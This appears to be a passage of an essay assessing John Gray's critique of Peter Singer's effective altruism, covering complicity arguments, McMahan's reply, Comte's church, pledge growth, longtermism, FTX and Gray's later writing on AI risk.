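Gray has a stronger case about what justifies the love. On a split-level theory, parents may favour their children because doing so has good results overall, and they should stop if it doesn't. Williams imagined a man who can save only one of two people in danger, one of whom is his wife. If he saves her because she is his wife *and* because morality permits husbands to save their wives in such situations, he has had "one thought too many". A split-level utilitarian can reply that the husband needn't think this during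 the rescue, but he would have to think it later if he asked himself why he had been right.

Amia Srinivasan makes the same point in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, her review of a book by Will MacAskill. She argues that you should console a bereaved friend because they are your friend, not because you've already done enough good elsewhere.

Singer says that you can love your own child and still recognize a point of view from which other children matter just as much. Gray could agree that this point of view exists, but he denies that it must take priority over all others.

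### The guard at Auschwitz

The most damaging passage Gray quotes is about careers. Singer asks whether someone who plans to give the salary away may work for a bank that funds a polluting mine. He says that, for people who judge actions by their consequences, someone is complicit in a harm only if they affect how likely it is. On this view, the banker isn't complicit if someone else would take the job and the mine would go ahead anyway.

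Singer then points out that this has implications "many people will reject". It implies that guards at Auschwitz weren't acting wrongly if refusing to serve would only have led to their replacement, perhaps by someone more brutal. Michael Cook's hostile article *What Charity Without God Looks Like* (2015) quotes the next sentence, where Singer says that this was probably sometimes true, since the alternative to guarding a camp was often the Russian front. Singer concludes that "strictly utilitarian effective altruists" must accept that at least some of the guards were not acting wrongly.

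Gray quotes the conclusion correctly but adds that Singer believes anyone who thinks otherwise is mistaken. Singer doesn't say that there. He says what follows for strict utilitarians, who can't adopt other views of complicity. His wording leaves other effective altruists free to adopt them. But Singer is a utilitarian himself, and he doesn't treat the implication as a reason to give up the theory. The implication is a fair objection to his moral philosophy, though not to effective altruism in general.

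Other reviewers went further than Gray. Cook wrote that Singer "ends up defending the guards", and Ravenscroft read Singer as saying that an effective altruist should take a guard's job if it paid best. Singer says only that some guards may not have acted wrongly.

Gray blames the verdict on negative responsibility, which he describes as the theory that people are responsible for evils they could have prevented. Almost everyone believes that to some extent. The controversial claim is that people are *as* responsible for harms they could have prevented as for harms they cause. On that view, a guard who resigns is as responsible for his replacement's extra cruelty as if he had inflicted it himself. His case has the same structure as George's, but the stakes are far higher.

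The verdict depends on whether the guard made no difference, which is hard to know. Srinivasan reports that MacAskill's careers organisation, 80,000 Hours, backed away from similar reasoning about banking, partly because people who go into banking probably increase the number of bankers. A ready supply of guards might likewise have made a camp easier to run. A strict utilitarian would also condemn any guard who could have secretly helped prisoners and didn't.

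But suppose the guard really would make no difference. Gray says that someone who still refuses to serve has made no error of reasoning. The Conversation's *Oskar Groening and our own guilt for crimes committed collectively* offers a good argument for his view. It discusses an SS man who kept an inventory of the victims' belongings at Auschwitz and went on trial in 2015. Groening had asked for a transfer, knowing that it would take him to a combat zone, and he accepted that he was morally guilty. Auschwitz couldn't have operated without the people who worked there, even if any one of them could have been replaced. If none of them did wrong because each was replaceable, it is hard to say who was responsible for running the camp.

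Gray goes too far, however, when he defends refusing to take part in such practices, even when taking part would prevent greater suffering, as ordinary moral integrity. MacAskill has compared philanthropic bankers to Oskar Schindler, who supplied munitions to the Nazis to save 1,200 Jews. The comparison is too generous to bankers, but most people admire Schindler, so ordinary morality evidently allows some complicity in evil when enough lives depend on it.

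### McMahan's reply

Jeff McMahan, then White's Professor of Moral Philosophy at Oxford, replied to Gray, Srinivasan and others in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*. He finds the critics "derisive and contemptuous in tone yet weak in argument", and complains that they mostly repeat Williams's arguments without defending them. One of these critics, Nakul Krishna, objects that utilitarians declare "the fact that I'm me" irrelevant from the start.

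McMahan supports his claim that effective altruism doesn't depend on utilitarianism by citing Singer's 1972 article and Peter Unger's *Living High and Letting Die*, which reached much the same conclusion while disavowing any moral theory. Halstead, Schubert and colleagues (2017) also insist in *Effective altruism* that the movement's ethics are much broader than utilitarianism.

That defends the case for giving, but not the book Gray was reviewing, in which Singer turns to Sidgwick to explain why people should do the most good. McMahan also grants that many or even most of those who write and act as effective altruists are utilitarians. Alice Crary argues in *Against 'Effective Altruism'* that the call to do the "most good" itself involves an abstract approach to ethics that leaves no room for views centred on virtue. If she is right, some of Gray's objections apply well beyond Singer, though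 still not to someone who gives a tenth of her income to malaria charities because it seems the decent thing to do.

McMahan's most original argument is that if the importance of my own projects exempts me from saving a stranger, it should also exempt me from the duty not to kill her, provided that killing her matters as much to my projects as not having to save her does. Nobody accepts that, so something must be wrong with the exemption.

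One answer is that the reason not to kill is stronger than the reason to save. Suppose saving a stranger would cost a woman everything she owns. Many people think she may refuse, but hardly anyone thinks she may kill a stranger to keep her possessions. The same loss can outweigh the reason to save but not the reason not to kill.

But this answer relies on the difference between killing and letting die, not on the fact that her life is hers. McMahan is right that personal projects can't settle the matter alone. Gray could supply the missing premise, because he rejects negative responsibility and so can say that people are more responsible for what they do than for what they fail to prevent. But he doesn't argue for this premise, and people who accept it can still think it very wrong to let someone die when saving them would require little sacrifice.

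A reader commenting on a reprint of the article on the Effective Altruism Forum gave another answer. The reader argued that McMahan assumes his opponents accept an impartial morality and want to be excused from it at times, when many of them think morality was never impartial. For them, morality is about being a good person, which involves special care for family and neighbours, justice towards everyone and some concern for people far away. Someone with this view needs no exemption from morality and still has moral reasons not to kill strangers.

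This is closer to what Gray believes, and McMahan's argument about killing does not refute it. But the same reader thinks that people are probably obliged to give a sizeable share of their money to the kind of charity GiveWell recommends, and rejecting impartiality does not remove that obligation.

McMahan thinks the critics' mockery suggests bad faith. He contrasts them with economists, some of whose objections he finds "quite forceful", such as the worry that aid helps dictators stay in power by providing what their governments should. Contempt did make Gray a worse reader of Croy and Wise, but it doesn't make an argument invalid, so a charge of bad faith doesn't answer the critics' arguments.

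McMahan also objects that Gray keeps appealing to what "most people" think. He points out that slave drivers acted in line with the common view of their time, and that early campaigners against slavery and for women's rights were ridiculed.

Gray can reply that he is asking why people should give up their convictions, and that Singer owes them a reason. The history of reform shows that some common beliefs were false, but not which of today's are. McMahan can't dismiss common belief altogether, because his own non-utilitarian case for giving relies on the common belief that it would be wrong to let a child drown.

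Singer can say that common moral beliefs conflict with one another. Most people condemn a man who walks past a child drowning in a pond, but don't condemn themselves for failing to save children abroad at a similar cost. In his Oxford lecture, Singer acknowledged that pointing out such a conflict only offers people a choice, since they could resolve it by deciding that it isn't wrong to let the child drown. Gray defends the morality of most people without saying how he would resolve the conflict.

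## The comparison with Comte's church and Gray's later New Statesman essays

Gray also thinks that a movement very like Singer's existed before and failed. Auguste Comte (1798–1857) taught that science alone gives real knowledge, and called his system positive philosophy. He invented the word "altruism", from the Latin for "others", and founded a church to make people practise it.

### Comte, Sorokin and Singer

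Comte believed that observation, experiment and measurement would settle moral questions as they settle questions in chemistry, so anyone who still disagreed had to be ignorant or irrational. To make people altruistic, however, he relied on a system of daily rituals rather than on better reasoning. In one, members of his church touched, at regular intervals, the parts of the skull that phrenologists associated with altruistic impulses. Gray writes in The New York Review of Books that Comte's positivism helped shape the thinking of George Eliot and Herbert Spencer in its heyday, though few people remember it now.

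He also mentions Pitirim Sorokin, a sociologist who founded the Center for Creative Altruism at Harvard in the late 1940s. Sorokin credited Comte with the idea that altruism could become a social movement, and agreed with him that it would have to grow out of love. He called the study of such love "amitology".

Singer trusts feeling much less. He cites a study in which some people saw a photograph of one child who needed an expensive life-saving drug, while others saw eight children who could be saved for the same sum. The people who saw the single child gave more. Singer calls this absurd and says that if empathy is the cause, "so much the worse" for empathy. In his view, effective altruists first recognise that the good of the whole matters, and the emotion follows.

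Gray acknowledges this difference but thinks Singer shares Comte's view that moral questions have objective answers. Singer does hold that view, but so do Catholics who believe adultery is objectively wrong, and they are not positivists. Comte was a positivist because he thought science could supply the answers. Singer uses science to find out how many cases of blindness a donation will prevent, but he relies on Sidgwick's axioms to explain why a stranger's blindness matters as much as his own. He thinks people grasp these axioms by reason. No experiment could confirm them, so a strict positivist would have to reject them. Gray discusses Singer's debt to Sidgwick at length in the same review but never explains how it fits the comparison with Comte.

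The comparison with Comte's church therefore adds little to Gray's philosophical case. If Singer's calculations leave out things that matter, value pluralism explains why, regardless of what happened to the church.

The comparison might still tell us something about how such movements survive. Comte and Sorokin would probably have expected a movement that relied on argument to struggle to keep its members. Effective altruism has acquired a good deal of communal life, as well as a public pledge. McBain (2023), in *Sam Bankman-Fried and the effective altruism delusion*, describes university chapters, conferences and an online forum, and former members told her that people in the movement worked together, slept together and saw the same therapists. These practices are less odd than the ritual of touching one's skull in Comte's church, but they may have partly served the same purpose of binding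 members together.

### The forecast

Gray ends by predicting that Singer's movement will go the way of Comte's church, now remembered as "an example of the follies of philosophy". In *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, McMahan complained of the critics' "disdain", and Gray's line has plenty of it, but his prediction can also be checked against how the movement has fared since.

Gray gave no date for his forecast, but thirty years, to 2045, seems a fair term. The forecast will have failed if organisations are still recruiting people to effective altruism then, and those people still choose causes by how much good their money does. It will have come true if recruitment has stopped and only historians use the name. The result could also be mixed, since donors might go on comparing charities by results long after the movement had disappeared, just as Comte's word "altruism" outlived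 his church. Gray would then be right that the movement would die out but wrong to call it a folly.

After eleven years, the forecast has not held up well. Giving What We Can had 644 members when Singer wrote. It announced its 10,000th pledger in *August News* (2025), a newsletter that also put pledgers' 2024 donations at more than $50 million. *A powerful community of effective givers*, also from Giving What We Can, now puts the count at 11,028, about seventeen times Singer's figure, with another 1,533 people on trial pledges. The organisation says its members have given $370 million through pledges and its community has moved $568 million in all.

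The total number of lifetime pledges can keep rising after enthusiasm has gone, because people who lose interest may never formally resign. New pledges are a better measure. Giving What We Can's *Announcing our 2026 strategy* (2026) reports about 1,100 new pledges in 2025 and a target of about 1,500 for 2026. It gives growth of 20 to 30 percent for new pledges and pledge donations, which implies roughly 850 to 920 new pledges in 2024. The organisation reported these figures itself and has an incentive to show growth, but a dying movement would probably struggle to attract new pledges at this rate.

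Singer's hopes haven't come true either. He thought effective altruism might "become mainstream", and eleven thousand people would fit into a modest football ground.

### Longtermism and the fall of FTX

Pledgers supply only a small part of the movement's money. In 2021 Benjamin Todd of 80,000 Hours estimated that donors had committed around $46 billion to effective altruism, more than a hundred times what pledgers have given through their pledges so far. Much of it came from a few very rich people, especially the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

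The causes changed too. In 2014 the vast majority of donations from Giving What We Can's members went to global health and development. By 2022 the charity had added animal welfare and the long-term future (University of Oxford, 2022). The focus on the long-term future reflects longtermism, MacAskill's name for the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority of our time. According to an Economist analysis that McBain cites, longtermist causes received 40 percent of the movement's funding by 2022, and much of that went to making artificial intelligence safe.

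The reasoning depends on a very large number of people being born in the future. In a 2021 paper, MacAskill suggested 10<sup>24</sup> as a reasonable estimate. By his calculation, $100 spent on preparing for pandemics could add 200 million future lives, while $100 given to a malaria charity would save 0.025 of a life. If a future life counts as much as a life saved today, the first gift does eight billion times as much good. The computer scientist Vaden Masrani objected that such estimates are "made-up numbers", and that anyone willing to adjust them could argue for defunding any charity.

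In *How philosophers are giving ideological cover to big AI*, Crary (2026) argues that longtermism was always part of the movement Gray dismissed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded a research institute concerned with advanced AI, used the phrase "effective altruism" in a blog post in 2007, four years before Ord and MacAskill named their movement. By 2006, Ord was working with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who had already argued that reducing risks to humanity's future in space should be the top moral priority. Crary concludes that longtermism came before effective altruism. Her evidence shows that the ideas and some of the people overlapped early on, but not that one movement grew out of the other. Still, Gray could have seen where part of the movement was heading from the chapter on preventing human extinction in Singer's book, which Gray's review ignores.

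MacAskill suggested to Sam Bankman-Fried, then a student, that he could do more good by getting rich and giving the money away than by becoming a doctor. Bankman-Fried made billions in cryptocurrency. In February 2022 he launched the FTX Future Fund, with MacAskill on its advisory board, and by June it claimed to have spent $132 million. Of that, $36.5 million went to organisations under one umbrella charity whose trustees MacAskill chaired. Bankman-Fried's exchange, FTX, went bankrupt in November 2022, owing customers about $8 billion, and a year later a New York court convicted him of fraud and money laundering.

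Bankman-Fried used to say that people who earn money to give it away should take bigger gambles. A second million does much less for its owner than the first, but it can buy nearly as many bednets. Anyone who maximises expected value will therefore take risks with charitable money that would be reckless with their own. That argument doesn't justify stealing from customers, and MacAskill responded to FTX's collapse by stressing that effective altruism requires honesty and respect for common-sense moral constraints. A follower of Gray might ask how secure those constraints are in a theory that values them for their results. This is a fair question, but utilitarians faced it long before FTX.

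However, FTX doesn't vindicate Gray's forecast, because he expected the movement to sink into obscurity and its trouble came from becoming rich. In 2015 he mocked people who felt guilty about ice cream. In 2022 the movement's umbrella charity owned Wytham Abbey, a fifteenth-century manor house near Oxford that cost £15 million, as a venue for conferences and retreats.

John Lanchester, in the London Review of Books, compares effective altruism to the Oxford Movement, an Anglo-Catholic revival that took shape in 1833. In 1845 its best-known member, John Henry Newman, became a Roman Catholic. His conversion was a colossal scandal, and it was what the movement's enemies had always predicted. This parallel fits FTX better than Comte's church does, and it is less discouraging for effective altruists, since Anglo-Catholicism survived Newman's departure.

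In 2026 the movement's opponents still regard it as powerful. In her talk that April, Crary called effective altruism a "ubiquitous" philanthropic tradition and accused longtermists of giving AI companies a moral excuse for the harm they do. She also thinks that Donald Trump's second term has shifted influence from those who fear AI to those who want it built as fast as possible. If so, effective altruists may have lost political influence while gaining members, and neither change looks much like the end of Comte's church.

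### What Gray wrote in the New Statesman

The New Statesman covered these events in some detail, but Gray didn't write the articles. McBain wrote the long account of Bankman-Fried. Marx (2022), in *Elon Musk's useful philosopher*, attacked MacAskill and longtermism just as FTX was collapsing. A month later, Dunn (2022), in *Sam Bankman-Fried exposes the moral conceit of effective altruism*, declared that Bankman-Fried's beliefs were religion rather than philosophy. That claim sounds a lot like Gray and could easily be misattributed to him.

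Gray's New Statesman essays from these years deal with technology and the hopes people place in it. Three are relevant to his disagreement with Singer, but none mentions effective altruism, and any connection with the 2015 review is an inference.

In *The human era is ending* (August 2023), Gray discusses the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that human survival depended on building an ultra-intelligent machine, but by 1998 thought "survival" should read "extinction". Gray has "little doubt" that AI threatens humankind. But he sees no prospect of humankind removing the threat, because companies and states are competing and there is no "species-wide agent" to guide the technology, only multitudes of people with conflicting values and purposes.

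The following January, in *The new age of magical thinking* (2024), he reviewed a history of Renaissance magicians and argued that the belief that science can free us from our conflicts is a faith in magic. He again discusses Comte, here for his theory that science is the final stage in the mind's evolution. This links the essay to the 2015 review, though Gray doesn't mention Singer. His examples suit his argument well. Farms produce more food than ever, yet armies still use hunger as a weapon. Transhumanists propose to engineer away humanity's faults, but somebody has to decide what those faults are, and Stalin might have counted compassion among them.

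The argument does little to weaken the case for the charities Singer recommends, because malaria and trachoma aren't conflicts of value. Gray grants in the same essay that vaccination and public sanitation transformed human life. His argument has more force against anyone who expects better data to end wars.

*AI will dissolve civilisation as we know it*, from April 2026, comes closest to the review in wording. Gray writes about Demis Hassabis, co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, whose early business plan offered machine intelligence as the answer to problems too complex for human brains. Gray objects that people disagree about what the problems are. For example, rising divorce rates may be a sign of family breakdown or of women's growing freedom, and assisted dying may reduce suffering or devalue some lives. He says more intelligence won't decide such questions because "conflicts of values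 are not technically soluble problems".

In 2015 Gray attributed to Comte the belief that ethical dilemmas were "soluble problems" like those of chemistry and physics. He now appears to be making the same objection to a new target. The objection has the same limit as before, because many urgent problems involve hardly any conflict about ends. For example, everyone in the dispute over trachoma wants to prevent blindness.

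Neither Gray nor the investor Peter Thiel mentions effective altruism, Singer or longtermism in their conversation in Oxford in October 2023, though one might expect the subject to come up. The *New Statesman* published an edited transcript as *John Gray and Peter Thiel* (2024). Gray describes a "quasi-religious" hope that science will rid the world of its deepest contradictions, and suggests that some people would despair without it. The rest of the conversation is about house prices, stagnation in science and the culture wars.

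### A billion dollars

Gray is known to have discussed effective altruists by name on only one later occasion, in a podcast. In Conversations with Tyler's *John Gray on Pessimism, Liberalism, and Theism* (2023), recorded on 24 October, the economist Tyler Cowen asked what cause Gray would support with a billion dollars. Gray chose conservation, either of whole environments or of rapidly disappearing species.

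He explained the choice by comparing two worlds. In one, 100 billion people live good lives and there are no other species. In the other, far fewer people live well amid a thriving biosphere. Gray prefers the second and says many of his value judgements are aesthetic. When Cowen asked which animals he would save, Gray favoured gorillas and tigers over ants, since most kinds of ants will probably survive whatever happens.

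He would not choose on the "highly speculative grounds" proposed by effective altruists and others, who extrapolate millions of years into the future. He called these "very unsound ways of moral reasoning" and said he would look ahead 50 or 100 years at most.

Part of this is close to how effective altruists think. Gray passes over ants because money would make little difference to them, which is a judgement about effectiveness. He disagrees with Singer about what is worth having. At Singer's price of $100 a case, a billion dollars would spare ten million people years of blindness, though the cost would surely rise well before that many had been treated. Gray doesn't mention this alternative. Later in the same conversation he says that he had cataract surgery a few months earlier, and calls it and modern dentistry "wonderful things".

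He could defend his choice. Extinction is permanent, and someone may care about the survival of gorillas for reasons that don't reduce to anybody's experiences. This is a much better example of a hard choice than the museum wing. But it would still leave ten million people without sight, and a donor who made it would owe them some explanation.

### Whether anyone can steer

Gray and the longtermists agree that advanced AI is dangerous. In the 2026 essay, he cites the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 percent chance that it will lead to human extinction within a few decades. He is closer to the longtermists on this point than to Crary, who doubts that language models will become agents. That doubt is hard to sustain now that AI agents do so much work on their own.

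Gray's complaint about speculation therefore doesn't discredit longtermists' work on AI. To illustrate how hard the far future is to predict, Ahmed (2022), writing in UnHerd, imagines a driver who runs a red light and so might miss a fly he would otherwise have hit. Centuries later, one of the fly's millions of descendants might bring a pandemic to Europe. But people can worry about a disaster that might happen by 2050 without foreseeing the year 3000. Hinton's timescale of a few decades falls well within the 50 to 100 years that Gray allows himself.

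The main disagreement is about whether humanity is an agent. MacAskill opens his 2022 book, *What We Owe the Future*, by asking readers to imagine living every human life, past and future, in order. According to *Prospect*, he then asks what choices they would want humanity to make. Gray thinks this question makes no sense. He told Cowen that a species isn't an agent, and that it is a category error to talk of humanity doing something.

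Gray is right that humanity never decides anything, but most longtermist proposals only need particular people or institutions to act. A donor can pay for research, a laboratory can delay a release, and two governments can sign a treaty. Even one person can be enough. Gray's own 2023 essay mentions Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who in 1983 prevented a nuclear war that a satellite malfunction might have started.

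Gray's better argument is that if America or Europe bans a line of research, China will continue it. Hassabis accepts that one or two companies or countries refusing to comply could be disastrous. Gray therefore approves of his decision not to sign the 2023 open letter calling for a pause, and writes that there is no "we" that could halt the process. This is a serious objection to plans for a global ban, but a weaker one to efforts to make a catastrophe somewhat less likely. By a longtermist's estimates, even a small reduction in that risk would be very valuable.

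Gray himself allows for something of the kind in the 2023 essay, where he says that some societies might manage to use AI mainly for purposes they think good. He takes a similar line on climate change in *The prophecies of Paul Kingsnorth* (2025), arguing that technology cannot save us from the environmental crisis but can help us adapt, with nuclear power and stronger coastal defences, provided there is peace. Building those defences would involve deciding where the money would do the most good.
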